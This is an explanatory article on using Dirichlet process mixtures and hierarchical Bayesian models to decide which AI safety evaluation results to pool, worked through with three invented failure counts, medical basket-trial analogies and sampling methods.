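# Dirichlet process mixtures for deciding which AI safety evaluation results to pool

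## What does it mean to pool evaluation results, and what can go wrong?

AI safety evaluations measure how often an AI system does something it should not do, such as helping with a request for a weapon. A system is usually tested on several benchmarks (fixed sets of test prompts or tasks), in several versions and settings. People who must make decisions about the system tend to want a single number, which requires pooling the results, or using the counts from different tests to make a common estimate. A Dirichlet process mixture is a Bayesian statistical model that helps decide which results to pool. It groups results by how well they fit a shared underlying rate and averages over all the ways of grouping them. Any such model still has the difficulty that two failure rates can look equal even though the tests measure different things.

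### Failures out of trials

A result here is a count of failures out of a number of trials, for one model on one benchmark or in one setting. The running example uses three invented results, each from 50 trials, with 2 failures in A, 3 in B, and 15 in C. The arithmetic is the same whether they come from one model on three benchmarks, three versions of a model on one benchmark, or a test and two live settings.

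Behind each result stands a failure rate, written $\theta$: the long-run probability that a trial ends in failure. Nobody observes $\theta$. If the trials are independent and each has the same chance of failing, the binomial formula links the rate to the count. The probability of $y$ failures in $n$ trials is

$$P(y \mid \theta) = \binom{n}{y}\,\theta^{y}(1-\theta)^{n-y}.$$

When the count is fixed and $\theta$ varies, this is called the likelihood. For A, the probability of the observed 2 failures is about 28% if the rate is 4%, about 2% if it is 13.3%, and practically zero if it is 30%.

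A Bayesian analysis also needs a prior, which is a distribution over $\theta$ chosen before seeing the data. The usual choice for a rate is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$. It has the same form as the likelihood, so multiplying the two just adds their exponents. A Beta($a$, $b$) prior and $y$ failures in $n$ trials therefore give a Beta($a+y$, $b+n-y$) posterior, with mean $(a+y)/(a+b+n)$. The Beta(1, 1) prior is flat, so it treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. With this prior, A's posterior is Beta(3, 49), with mean 3/52, or 5.8%. This is a little above the raw 4% because the flat prior has the same effect on the mean as adding one failure and one success to the data.

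### Everything together, or everything apart

Stan, an open-source project for Bayesian modelling, has a tutorial on repeated yes/no trials. The tutorial distinguishes complete pooling, where every item has the same chance of success, from no pooling, where the chances are unrelated.

Complete pooling of A, B and C gives 20 failures in 150 trials, or 13.3%, which fits none of the three. It is more than double the observed rate of A or B and less than half that of C. If C's true rate were 13.3%, 15 failures in 50 would occur about once in 900 tries. Pooling also makes the evaluator more certain of this ill-fitting rate. With a flat prior, the pooled 95% interval runs from about 9% to 20%, which is narrower than the interval for any single result and contains none of the three observed rates.

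Estimating each failure rate separately (no pooling) avoids this problem but is less precise. With a flat prior on each rate, the 95% interval runs from 1.2% to 13.5% for A, from 2.2% to 16.2% for B, and from about 19% to 44% for C. An evaluator who needs to know whether A's failure rate is under 5% learns little from 50 trials.

Fifty trials is not unusually few. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, list current benchmarks with 15 competition problems (AIME), 75 machine-learning competitions (MLE-bench) and about 300 mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems (FrontierMath). Large benchmarks also give smaller samples when an evaluator analyses their sub-tasks separately, as Bowyer and colleagues think one should. Cost keeps samples small because a single task for an AI agent can use hundreds of dollars' worth of computation.

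Common practice also hides how uncertain the results are at these sample sizes. Most evaluators who report error bars at all use the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, a method that assumes large samples. Bowyer and colleagues tested it on 80,000 simulated evaluations with known true rates, of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each. At 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and at smaller sizes coverage was lower still. For A the method gives −1.4% to 9.4%, and B's interval also starts below zero. With no failures in 50 trials, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the failure rate were known to be exactly zero, whereas the flat-prior interval extends to about 7%.

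Bowyer and colleagues recommend the flat-prior posterior described above, or a corrected classical interval that behaves much like it. Both methods repair the interval but add no information, and the repaired interval for A is still 12 percentage points wide. An evaluator who cannot run more trials can get more information only from the other results.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling estimates a separate rate for each result, using the other results to inform the estimate. The evaluator treats the rates as draws from one population and estimates the population and the rates together. In Stan's description, complete pooling corresponds to a population with zero variance and no pooling to one with infinite variance, so the population's estimated variance controls how much each rate's estimate depends on the other results.

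Suppose the population is a Beta distribution with mean 13.3% and a weight of $\kappa$ trials, where $\kappa = a + b$. Each posterior mean is then a weighted average of the observed rate and 13.3%, with weights $n$ and $\kappa$:

| Result | Observed | $\kappa = 5$ | $\kappa = 50$ | Complete pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0% | 4.8% | 8.7% | 13.3% |
| B | 6.0% | 6.7% | 9.7% | 13.3% |
| C | 30.0% | 28.5% | 21.7% | 13.3% |

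Moving an estimate away from its own data can make it more accurate, because chance makes observed rates vary more than true rates do. The highest and lowest observed rates in a set are therefore likely to be extreme partly by luck, and pulling them toward the average corrects for some of that luck. Efron (2010), in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, retells the classic baseball example. Carl Morris took the batting averages of 18 players after 45 attempts each in the 1970 season and pulled every one toward the group average of 0.265. The adjusted averages predicted the rest of the season with less than a third of the total squared error of the raw ones.

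James and Stein proved that, with four or more such estimates and normally distributed errors, this kind of shrinking lowers the expected total squared error whatever the true values are. The theorem covers only the total, not each estimate. Roberto Clemente had the best average of the 18 players, at 0.400. Shrinking lowered his prediction to 0.294, and he then hit 0.346. The prediction was too low by about as much as his raw average was too high, so some shrinking was right for him, but he got far too much of it. Pericchi and Pérez (2025), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, attribute this to the formula, which moves every player's average the same proportion of the way to the group mean. They point out that assuming a wider population does not fix the problem, since it also reduces the shrinking for the ordinary players.

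In safety work the exceptional case is often the one that matters, and nobody approves a model because the total squared error over its benchmarks is small. In the column for $\kappa = 50$, pooling has lowered the alarming result from 30% to 21.7% because of two other results that may be unrelated to it.

An evaluator who estimates $\kappa$ from the data would not end up there, because the results for A, B and C differ too much. Matching the observed spread to the spread the model predicts gives a rough estimate of $\kappa$ near 5, which leaves C's estimate at 28.5%. But that value of $\kappa$ also nearly eliminates borrowing between A and B, whose results are similar and could make each other's estimates more precise. Pooled without C, A and B have 5 failures in 100 trials, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 11%, narrower than either has alone. A model with a single population and a single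 spread cannot pool A and B closely while leaving C out.

### When are results exchangeable?

Partial pooling of this kind rests on judging the results exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them would not change what one believes about them before seeing the data. An evaluator can be sure that the rates differ and still judge the results exchangeable, as long as nothing known beforehand indicates which rates will be high. By a theorem of the probabilist Bruno de Finetti, if exchangeability holds for a series of results that could go on indefinitely, one can treat their rates as independent draws from a common, unknown distribution, as the partial-pooling model does. The population described by this distribution need not exist. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, a paper on combining medical studies, calls it imaginary and warns against the common misreading that the studies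 are a sample from a larger collection of studies.

The judgement fails in Clemente's case. As Efron notes, baseball fans knew before the season that he was an unusually good hitter, so for them the 18 names were not interchangeable, and the calculation ignored that knowledge. Similarly, if an evaluator knows that C's prompts came from experts trying to break the model's safeguards while A's and B's were plain requests, the three labels are not interchangeable. Pooling all three as exchangeable would pull C's estimate down and the others up for no good reason.

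The strength of the exchangeability assumption depends on what is pooled. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) makes this point about subgroups of patients in drug trials. When patients are divided by one variable, such as region, there is often no prior reason to expect any particular region to respond differently, so exchangeability is reasonable. Pooling across sex and region together requires a substantially stronger assumption, because the levels of one variable may be more closely related to each other than to the levels of another. Pooling several sets of harmful requests looks like pooling across regions. Pooling a set of harmful requests with a test of hacking skill and a log of live conversations looks more like pooling across sex and region, or worse, since the three may not measure the same thing at all.

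The data also can't confirm that the results are exchangeable. *Strengthening health technology assessment for cancer treatments in Europe* describes exchangeability between clinical trials as not verifiable, because it requires the trials to be alike in everything that alters the treatment's effect, and some of those factors go unrecorded. The counts can cast doubt on the assumption, as C does here, but agreement between counts is weaker evidence for it than it looks.

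### How AI evaluators pool now

Many evaluation reports still give one average per model with no measure of uncertainty. The fullest attempt to do better is *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework of hierarchical Bayesian models for evaluation data from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The framework groups repeated attempts by item (one question or task), items by subdomain (such as a particular coding benchmark), and subdomains by domain (such as coding), with the same structure for each language model under test. Each lower-level estimate comes from a normal distribution, on the log-odds scale, centred on the estimate above it. The data from one reasoning benchmark therefore affect the estimate for another, and both estimates are pulled toward the average for the reasoning domain.

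In their first worked case, Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. (They count successes, whereas A, B and C count failures, but the mathematics is the same.) The hierarchical model estimated a success rate of 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). Pooling all the answers gives an overall score of roughly 78%, because five-sixths of the items are reasoning items. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance is midway between the two domains, with an interval that spans both, which Luettgau and colleagues consider an improvement over the raw average.

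Using the midpoint does stop a benchmark's size from setting its weight, but the midpoint may not describe anything, since the model performs at that level in neither domain. The 47% for coding also combines two different results. A second analysis splits coding into its two benchmarks and gives Claude an interval of 34% to 40% on DS-1000, which has 1,000 of the items. The result on the other 257 items, from MBPP, must be near 86% for the total to reach 47%. The tight interval of 44% to 49% therefore describes neither coding benchmark, for the same reason that 13.3% describes none of A, B and C. The first analysis left out the subdomains to keep the illustration simple, but a reader who saw only its output would not know that the two coding results differ.

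With thousands of items per domain, partial pooling barely changed the domain estimates, so the example tests the method where it matters least. The assumptions would matter more in a small evaluation. The prior for how much domains differ has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, or about 2.5 percentage points for rates near 50%, but coding and reasoning differed by about 1.8 in log-odds. Thousands of answers can outweigh such a prior, but with only fifty it would have much more influence on the estimates.

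Simulations suggest that hierarchical models do well on small samples. Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions that come in sets, such as several about one passage of text. Of the methods they tried, only a hierarchical Bayesian one gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. However, they generated the data from the same hierarchical model they then fitted, so exchangeability held by construction.

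The trials within a result can also violate the assumptions. In a third case, Luettgau and colleagues found that models tested on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, mostly either passed or failed a task on every attempt. Ten attempts at one such task give hardly more information than one, so a plain binomial model, which treats them as ten independent trials, overstates what the evaluator knows. A version that gives each task its own pass rate fitted better.

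### Who decides which results belong together?

In HiBayES, the analyst decides which results to pool by laying out the levels. The user also chooses the groupings in a newer tool from the institute, described by Pilditch (2026) in *Knowing When to Stop*. The tool ends an evaluation early once the estimates are precise enough, and it partially pools the items within each grouping to reach that precision. Pilditch lists exchangeability within a grouping as a condition of valid use and recommends a separate grouping for each combination of factors that might matter, such as model, task and difficulty. Coarser groupings may hide real differences, but they reach the required precision sooner, so a user who is short of money has a reason to make them too broad.

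Researchers sometimes use the data to decide whether to pool results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports an experiment on whether access to a language model helps novices with laboratory work, compared with the internet alone. The researchers fitted their participant-level model in two forms, one with the five tasks separate and one with partial pooling across all five, and chose the pooled form because it predicted held-out data better. This is a principled way to choose, but they compared only two arrangements. They did not test, for example, a model that pools three of the tasks and keeps the other two separate.

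Another option is to compare intervals. Luettgau and colleagues suggest calling two models equivalent on an evaluation when the narrower interval lies inside the wider one. But an interval can be wide simply because there is little data. One failure in five trials gives a 95% interval from about 4% to 64%, which contains C's interval, yet few people would conclude from five trials that the two rates are the same.

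Efron ran into the problem when comparing brain scans of six dyslexic children and six other children at 15,443 points. Testing all the points together, with the expected share of false alarms held to 10%, flagged 198 of them. Testing the front and back halves of the brain separately flagged 281 in the front and none in the back. Efron did not claim to know which analysis was correct, and noted that the line between front and back was arbitrary.

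Results A, B and C can be divided into non-overlapping groups in five ways, called partitions: all together, all apart, or one of three pairs with the remaining result on its own. Each method above either starts from one partition that somebody chose or selects one from a short list. A Dirichlet process mixture instead assigns a probability to all five partitions.

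## How does a Dirichlet process mixture decide which results to pool?

The usual hierarchical models treat failure rates as draws from a smooth population, such as a Beta or a normal distribution. These models can pull A's estimate toward B's, but they give zero probability to the two rates being equal, because two draws from a smooth distribution are never exactly the same. A Dirichlet process mixture replaces the smooth population with a discrete one, which puts all its probability on separate points. Results that land on the same point share a failure rate and form a cluster. The locations of the points and their probabilities are not known in advance, so the model uses the Dirichlet process as a prior over discrete distributions.

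### A prior over distributions

Thomas Ferguson introduced the Dirichlet process in *A Bayesian Analysis of Some Nonparametric Problems* (1973). He wanted a prior broad enough to cover almost any distribution, with a posterior that a person could still compute. The process has two settings. The base distribution, $G_0$, is the analyst's guess at the population, and the random distributions drawn from the process average out to it. The concentration parameter, $\alpha$, controls how much a single draw tends to differ from that average.

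The definition uses the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution from two shares to any number of random shares that add up to one. Cut the range of possible failure rates into pieces $S_1, \dots, S_k$. A random distribution $G$ follows a Dirichlet process if, for every such cut,

$$(G(S_1), \dots, G(S_k)) \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha G_0(S_1), \dots, \alpha G_0(S_k)).$$

For example, with a flat base distribution and $\alpha = 1$, the probability that $G$ gives to failure rates below 10% follows a Beta(0.1, 0.9) distribution. The mean is 10%, as the flat base distribution requires, but this probability is under 1% in about 62% of draws, because most draws have no sizeable lump in that range and a few have a large one.

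Ferguson proved that distributions drawn from a Dirichlet process are discrete with probability one, even when the base distribution is smooth. He considered this a drawback because values sampled from such a distribution eventually repeat exactly. Suppose a statistician tests whether data come from a uniform distribution and uses a Dirichlet process with a uniform base distribution to describe the alternative. The best rule is to reject uniformity only if two observations are exactly equal, which almost no one would want from such a test. However, exact repeats are the reason to use the process for deciding which results to pool.

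### Breaking a stick

Ferguson's definition gives the properties of $G$ without an easy recipe for producing one. Sethuraman (1994), in *A Constructive Definition of Dirichlet Priors*, supplied the recipe, now known as stick-breaking. Start with a stick of length 1, which represents all the probability there is to hand out. Break off a random fraction $v_1$, drawn from a Beta(1, $\alpha$) distribution, and place that much probability on a failure rate drawn from $G_0$. Then break a fresh random fraction $v_2$ off what remains, place it on a second rate drawn from $G_0$, and continue forever. The $j$-th point receives the weight

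$$w_j = v_j \prod_{i<j} (1 - v_i).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, each fraction is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose the first three fractions are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and the failure rates drawn with them are 5%, 31% and 8%. Then $G$ puts probability 0.6 on 5%, 0.2 on 31% and 0.06 on 8%, and divides the remaining 0.14 among further rates. Two results drawn from this $G$ have at least a 40% chance of sharing a rate, including a 36% chance that both have the 5% rate.

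There are infinitely many points, but the later ones carry very little weight on average. At $\alpha = 1$ each break takes half the remaining stick on average, so the expected remainder after ten breaks is about 0.1%. The analyst therefore does not have to fix the number of clusters beforehand. Three results can occupy at most three of the points, and the data help determine how many.

### Drawing the rates one at a time

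One can also work out what the process implies for the results without writing down $G$. Ferguson showed that, given some values drawn from $G$, the posterior is also a Dirichlet process. The original guess $G_0$ keeps a weight of $\alpha$, and each observed value adds a weight of 1. After $i$ values, the next one is therefore a new draw from $G_0$ with probability $\alpha/(\alpha + i)$, and it copies any particular earlier value with probability $1/(\alpha + i)$.

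Blackwell and MacQueen (1973), in *Ferguson Distributions Via Polya Urn Schemes*, derived the Dirichlet process from this copying rule. In the old urn scheme they started with, someone draws a ball, notes its colour and returns it with another ball of the same colour. They extended the scheme to a continuous range of colours and proved that the proportions in the urn converge to a random discrete distribution, which follows Ferguson's process. Given that distribution, the draws are independent. The urn, the stick-breaking construction and Ferguson's definition therefore describe the same model.

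The usual analogy is the Chinese restaurant process, in which results are customers and clusters are tables. Customers enter one by one. Each sits at an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new table with probability proportional to $\alpha$. Each table has one failure rate, drawn from $G_0$ when its first customer sits down.

Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and A, B and C arrive in that order. A starts a table. B joins A with probability 1/2 and otherwise starts a new table. If A and B sit together, C joins them with probability 2/3 and otherwise sits alone. If they sit apart, C joins A, joins B or sits alone, each with probability 1/3.

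Ferguson interprets $\alpha$ as the analyst's faith in $G_0$, measured in numbers of observations. On that reading, a very small $\alpha$ expresses little faith in $G_0$. But it also implies that most of the probability is concentrated on a few points, which is a strong assumption about how many results share a rate.

### The prior probability of a partition

The prior probability of any partition is the product of the probabilities of the steps that produce it. To get A and B together and C alone, B joins A with probability 1/2, and then C starts a new table with probability 1/3, so the partition has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. If C had come in first, followed by A and B, the same partition would still have probability 1/6.

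In general, let there be $J$ results in $K$ clusters, with $m_k$ results in cluster $k$. The first member of a cluster contributes a factor of $\alpha$, the second a factor of 1, the third a factor of 2, and so on, which gives $\alpha(m_k - 1)!$ for the whole cluster. The denominators are $\alpha$, $\alpha + 1$ and so on up to $\alpha + J - 1$, whoever sits where. Hence

$$P(\text{partition}) = \frac{\alpha^K \prod_{k=1}^{K} (m_k - 1)!}{\alpha(\alpha+1)\cdots(\alpha+J-1)}.$$

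Antoniak (1974) worked out these probabilities in *Mixtures of Dirichlet Processes with Applications to Bayesian Nonparametric Problems*, including the simplest case, in which two draws tie with probability $1/(\alpha + 1)$. For three results and $\alpha = 1$, the denominator is 6. The partition that pools all three has weight 2! = 2 and prior probability 1/3. The other four partitions each have weight 1 and prior probability 1/6.

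The formula contains only the sizes of the clusters, so the results are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the labels A and C leaves the prior probability unchanged. The prior also contains no information about what the tests are. Pooling two refusal benchmarks has the same prior probability as pooling one refusal benchmark with a test of hacking skill.

The formula gives more probability to lopsided groupings than to even ones. With ten results and $\alpha = 1$, a particular split into nine and one is 70 times as probable as a particular split into five and five. There are 126 possible five-five splits and only 10 possible nine-one splits, but the nine-one splits together are still more than five times as probable as the five-five splits together. This prior therefore does not reflect the view of an evaluator who expects two families of benchmarks of about equal size.

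### Adding the counts

So far the rates have been observable, and in practice the evaluator sees only counts. The full model has three lines:

$$y_i \sim \text{Binomial}(n_i, \theta_i), \qquad \theta_i \sim G, \qquad G \sim \text{DP}(\alpha, G_0).$$

In a Dirichlet process mixture, the observations are noisy versions of the values drawn from $G$ (here, the rates). Antoniak studied the general case. If we could observe the rates directly, we could see which ones are equal. With noisy data, several patterns of ties are possible, so the posterior for $G$ is a weighted mixture of Dirichlet processes. Antoniak's worked example uses normally distributed data. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of a Binomial Parameter Via Mixtures of Dirichlet Processes* (Berry and Christensen, 1979) covers binomial counts and gives explicit estimates for two and three results.

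A general formula for any number of binomial results appears in Liu (1996), in *Nonparametric Hierarchical Bayes via Sequential Imputations*. Within a cluster the model treats all the trials as one large sample, so the data matter only through the cluster's total failures $Y_k$ and total trials $N_k$. With a flat base distribution, the posterior probability of a partition is proportional to

$$\alpha^K \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{(m_k - 1)!}{(N_k + 1)\binom{N_k}{Y_k}}.$$

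The numerators come from the prior on partitions. Each denominator comes from averaging the likelihood $\theta^{Y_k}(1-\theta)^{N_k - Y_k}$ over all rates from 0 to 1. Liu shows that the estimates approach complete pooling as $\alpha$ goes to zero and no pooling as $\alpha$ grows without limit.

The model assumes that results in the same cluster have exactly the same failure rate. Two different benchmarks almost certainly do not, so a cluster is best read as a set of results whose differences are too small for the counts to show clearly. Some analysts prefer a looser model, such as the one Lee (2026) uses in *Design-Conditional Prior Elicitation for Dirichlet Process Mixtures*, where the members of a cluster share a mean and a variance but their individual effects vary around that mean. Lee adds that clusters need not correspond to substantive groups, and this applies at least as much to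 the model with identical rates.

### When is it better to merge two results?

The method centres on the merging Bayes factor, which is the probability of the counts if two results share a rate, divided by the probability of the same counts if each result has its own rate.

The second probability is easy to calculate when the base distribution over rates is flat, because every possible number of failures is then equally probable before the test. A result with $n$ trials has $n + 1$ possible counts, so each has probability $1/(n+1)$. A and B have 51 possible counts each, so the probability of the observed pair under separate rates is 1/51 × 1/51, or 1 in 2,601.

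If the two share a rate, the calculation has two steps. The combined sample has 100 trials, so each total from 0 to 100 has probability 1/101, including the observed total of 5. Then those 5 failures must happen to split as 2 in A and 3 in B. Under a shared rate every trial is equally likely to be one of the failures, so the chance of that split is

$$\frac{\binom{50}{2}\binom{50}{3}}{\binom{100}{5}} = \frac{1{,}225 \times 19{,}600}{75{,}287{,}520} \approx 0.319.$$

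Dividing the shared probability by the separate one gives the general formula:

$$\text{BF} = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{n_1+n_2+1} \times \frac{\binom{n_1}{y_1}\binom{n_2}{y_2}}{\binom{n_1+n_2}{y_1+y_2}}.$$

For A and B this is 25.75 × 0.319, or about 8.2, so the counts are about eight times as probable under one shared rate as under two separate rates.

The first factor in the formula favours a shared rate, which is the simpler explanation. Two separate flat priors spread their probability over 2,601 pairs of counts, most of them far apart, while a shared rate concentrates it on pairs with similar counts. The second factor lowers the Bayes factor when the results disagree. For A and C, the second factor is the chance that 17 failures in 100 trials would split into 2 and 15, which is about 0.0004, and the Bayes factor falls to 0.011. For B and C, the Bayes factor is 0.037, or odds of about 27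 to 1 against sharing.

Here, agreement is weaker evidence for pooling than disagreement is against it. Fifty trials per result can show fairly convincingly that two rates differ when one is 4% and the other 30%. But if A and B had both shown 2 failures in 50, the Bayes factor for pooling would have been only about 9.9, because the underlying rates could still differ by several percentage points.

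### The five partitions of A, B and C

Three results need one more number, the Bayes factor for putting all of them together. It has the same form:

$$\frac{51^3}{151} \times \frac{\binom{50}{2}\binom{50}{3}\binom{50}{15}}{\binom{150}{20}} \approx 0.013.$$

Each partition's posterior probability is its prior weight times its Bayes factor against full separation, divided by the sum of these products over all five partitions. At $\alpha = 1$ the products are 8.213 for {A, B} with C alone, 1 for all three separate, 0.037 for {B, C} with A alone, 0.011 for {A, C} with B alone, and 2 × 0.013 = 0.026 for all three together, which sum to 9.287.

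| Partition | Prior | Bayes factor | Posterior | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B}, {C} | 1/6 | 8.2 | 0.884 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 30.8% |
| {A}, {B}, {C} | 1/6 | 1 | 0.108 | 5.8% | 7.7% | 30.8% |
| {B, C}, {A} | 1/6 | 0.037 | 0.004 | 5.8% | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| {A, B, C} | 1/3 | 0.013 | 0.003 | 13.8% | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| {A, C}, {B} | 1/6 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 17.6% | 7.7% | 17.6% |
| Weighted average | | | | 5.9% | 6.2% | 30.7% |

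The last three columns give the posterior mean of each failure rate under a flat prior, computed from the combined counts of its cluster. When A and B are pooled, they have 5 failures in 100 trials, so the posterior mean for both is 6/102, or 5.9%.

Complete pooling was the most probable partition before the data, but its probability then fell from one in three to about one in 350. C's averaged estimate is 30.7%, compared with 30.8% when estimated alone, so the other two results have almost no influence on it. Unlike the single-population model, this model still pools A and B closely. B's estimate falls from 7.7% to 6.2%. A's mean hardly changes, but its 95% interval narrows from 1.2%–13.5% to about 2%–12%.

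Every number in the table comes from six counts, a flat base distribution and the choice of $\alpha$. If A tested requests for help with weapons and B tested requests for help with tax fraud, the probability of {A, B}, {C} would still be 0.884. That figure concerns only whether the two failure rates are equal, not whether the two benchmarks measure the same construct (the property a benchmark is meant to measure).

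### Why average over the partitions?

Using only the leading partition would understate the risk, even though it has 88% of the probability. Suppose the evaluator's policy is to hold back a model whose failure rate on B may exceed 10%. If A and B share a rate, the probability that it exceeds 10% is 5.4%. If all three rates are separate, the probability for B is 23.6%, because the estimate for B then relies only on its own 50 trials. Averaging over all five partitions gives 8.0%. Reporting the leading partition's 5.4% would understate the risk by about a third, because it ignores the 12% chance that this grouping is wrong.

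Nobody observes which rates are equal, so the ordinary rules of probability require averaging over the partition, as with any other unknown quantity. Antoniak shows this with two normal observations. He takes one estimate that applies if the underlying values are tied and another that applies if they are separate, and weights each by the posterior probability of its case. He notes that the second observation is also a reason to revise the estimate for the first, because the underlying values may be tied.

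Averaging also makes the pooling gradual. If B had shown 4 or 5 failures instead of 3, the probability that it shares a rate with A would have dropped a little, and B's estimate would have moved smoothly toward its own data. A rule that picks one partition has a threshold where one extra failure can make an estimate jump.

### When there are too many partitions to list

Three results have only five partitions, but ten have 115,975 and twenty have about 52 trillion. Berry and Christensen remarked that the calculations become enormous beyond two or three results, and proposed approximations. According to Escobar (1994), the simulation methods that followed in the 1980s could be very inefficient because they drew samples without using the data.

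The standard solution is Gibbs sampling, a simulation that updates one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed. It visits partitions in proportion to their posterior probability, so the evaluator can replace a sum over trillions of partitions with an average over a few thousand sampled ones. For binomial counts a common version works like this:

1. Start from any partition, for example with every result alone.
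2. Take one result out of its cluster.
3. For each remaining cluster, compute the number of results in it times the probability of the removed count given that cluster's totals. For a new cluster, compute $\alpha$ times the probability of the count under the base distribution.
4. Put the result into one of these clusters at random, with probabilities proportional to those numbers.
5. Do the same for every other result, record the partition, and repeat the whole cycle thousands of times.

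With a flat base distribution, the number in step 3 for joining a cluster with $m$ results, $Y$ failures and $N$ trials is

$$m \times \frac{(N+1)\binom{N}{Y}\binom{n}{y}}{(N+n+1)\binom{N+n}{Y+y}},$$

and the number for a new cluster is $\alpha/(n+1)$.

If A, B and C start in separate clusters and B is updated first, joining A has a weight of 8.2 and joining C a weight of 0.037, relative to staying alone. B therefore joins A with probability 88.8%, stays alone with probability 10.8% and joins C with probability 0.4%. If B does join A, the next update might be for C. The cluster {A, B} has twice the prior weight of a single result because it has two members, but its counts fit C so poorly that C joins it with a probability of only 0.3%. Over many cycles, the share of time spent in each partition approaches its posterior probability in the table.

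These steps don't use the distribution $G$ itself. Liu explains that drawing $G$ directly is impractical because it has infinitely many points, and credits Escobar with a sampler that integrates it out and MacEachern with a much more efficient version. Other samplers keep an explicit version of $G$. According to *Gibbs Sampling Methods for Stick-Breaking Priors*, this has advantages for both computation and inference.

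Liu preferred another method, sequential imputation. It goes through the results in order, draws each rate given the earlier rates and the current count, and then weights each complete set of draws by how well it fits the data. The weights can be very uneven. In Liu's main example, 10,000 sets of draws were equivalent to only about 227 independent ones at $\alpha = 1$, and about 26 at $\alpha = 0.1$.

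Gibbs sampling moves one result at a time, so it can take a long time to split a large cluster in half if the intermediate partitions are all improbable. An evaluator should therefore run it from several starting partitions and check that the answers agree.

Analysts no longer need to program this themselves, because NIMBLE, an open-source package for Bayesian modelling, has the Chinese restaurant process built in. Its tutorial applies the process to heart attacks in 48 trials of the diabetes drug Avandia, using the looser model in which trials in a cluster share a distribution of effects. The sampler runs for 22,000 cycles, discards the first 2,000 and keeps every tenth after that. Most of the retained partitions have just one cluster, so the flexible model comes close to the ordinary single-population model it was meant to improve on.

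### From sampled partitions to one grouping

The output of a sampler is a long list of partitions, and the cluster numbers in it are arbitrary. Cluster 1 in one partition may be cluster 3 in the next, so it makes no sense to average the labels. Whether two results are in the same cluster does not depend on the labels. The fraction of sampled partitions that put two results together estimates their co-clustering probability, which is the posterior probability that they share a failure rate. The full set of these probabilities forms a square matrix. For A, B and C the table of partitions gives it exactly:

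| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.887 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.887 | 1 | 0.007 |
| C | 0.004 | 0.007 | 1 |

A and B are together in two of the five partitions, so their entry is 0.884 + 0.003 = 0.887. Before the data, at $\alpha = 1$, every off-diagonal entry was 0.5.

Readers often still want a single grouping. With dozens of results, the partition the sampler visited most often can be an unreliable choice, because even the most probable partition may have a tiny share of the probability and the sampler may hardly ever return to it. A common alternative is to choose the grouping with the lowest expected Binder loss, which is a sum over pairs of results. Each pair that the grouping puts together adds the posterior probability that the two results belong apart, and each pair that it separates adds the posterior probability that they belong together. The loss is 0.113 + 0.004 + 0.007 =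 0.124 for {A, B}, {C} and 0.898 for full separation, so the summary agrees with the table.

A single grouping can hide how uncertain the evidence is. If we replace A with an invented result D, which has 8 failures in 50, between B's 3 and C's 15, the posterior is 0.412 for {B, D}, {C}, 0.269 for {C, D}, {B}, 0.215 for all apart, 0.095 for all together and 0.008 for {B, C}, {D}. D shares a rate with B with probability 0.507 and with C with probability 0.365. The pairwise rule picks {B, D}, {C}, whose total of 0.961 is only slightly lower than the 0.975 for full separation. Under that grouping, D's estimated failure rate is 11.8%. Averaging over all the partitions gives 16.7%, close to the 16% observed, because the pulls toward B and C nearly cancel.

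The number of clusters can mislead in a similar way. Liu's main example records how many times a thumbtack landed point up in each of 320 series of nine flicks. Two people flicked 16 tacks on 10 surfaces. At $\alpha = 1$, the estimated distribution of point-up rates had two peaks, which Liu tentatively attributed to a difference between the two people. Yet the average number of clusters was 6.3, the same as under the prior, and a maximum-likelihood method found three groups in the same counts. An evaluator who took the number of clusters as the number of real groups could have answered three or six, although the most natural explanation involved two people.

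A sensible report therefore gives the failure rates and their intervals from the average over partitions, along with the co-clustering matrix. It may also show a single grouping to describe the matrix, but the rates should not be recomputed from that grouping.

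## How does this rule differ from other ways of borrowing information?

Most alternatives to the Dirichlet process mixture come from medicine, especially basket trials. A basket trial gives one drug to several groups of patients, called baskets, who have different diseases but share a genetic mutation. A basket often has only about 20 to 50 patients, according to *A Clustering Approach for Basket Trials Based on Treatment Response Trajectories* (2025). The statistician therefore has much the same problem as an evaluator with results A, B and C. The alternative models differ mainly in the patterns of rates they allow.

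The basket-trial literature often calls two baskets "exchangeable" when a model shares information between them. This usage can be confused with exchangeability as a judgement made before seeing the data.

### A single centre

In the ordinary hierarchical model, every failure rate varies around one centre. The usual version works with log-odds:

$$y_i \sim \text{Binomial}(n_i, \theta_i), \qquad \text{logit}(\theta_i) \sim N(\mu, \sigma^2).$$

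The Beta version has the same structure, and a large weight $\kappa$ corresponds to a small variance $\sigma^2$. With a Beta prior of mean 13.3% and a weight of 20 trials, the estimates for A, B and C are 6.7%, 8.1% and 25.2%. A's estimate is above B's observed rate of 6% because 15 of the 20 failures used to calculate the prior mean come from C.

A full hierarchical model would estimate the weight instead of fixing it, but three results contain little information about it. With the centre held at 13.3%, the observed counts are almost equally probable at a weight of 5 and a weight of 20, and about a third as probable at 50. Over that range, C's estimate falls by almost seven percentage points. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the prior on the spread, and Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023) point out in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*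 that statisticians disagree about which prior to use.

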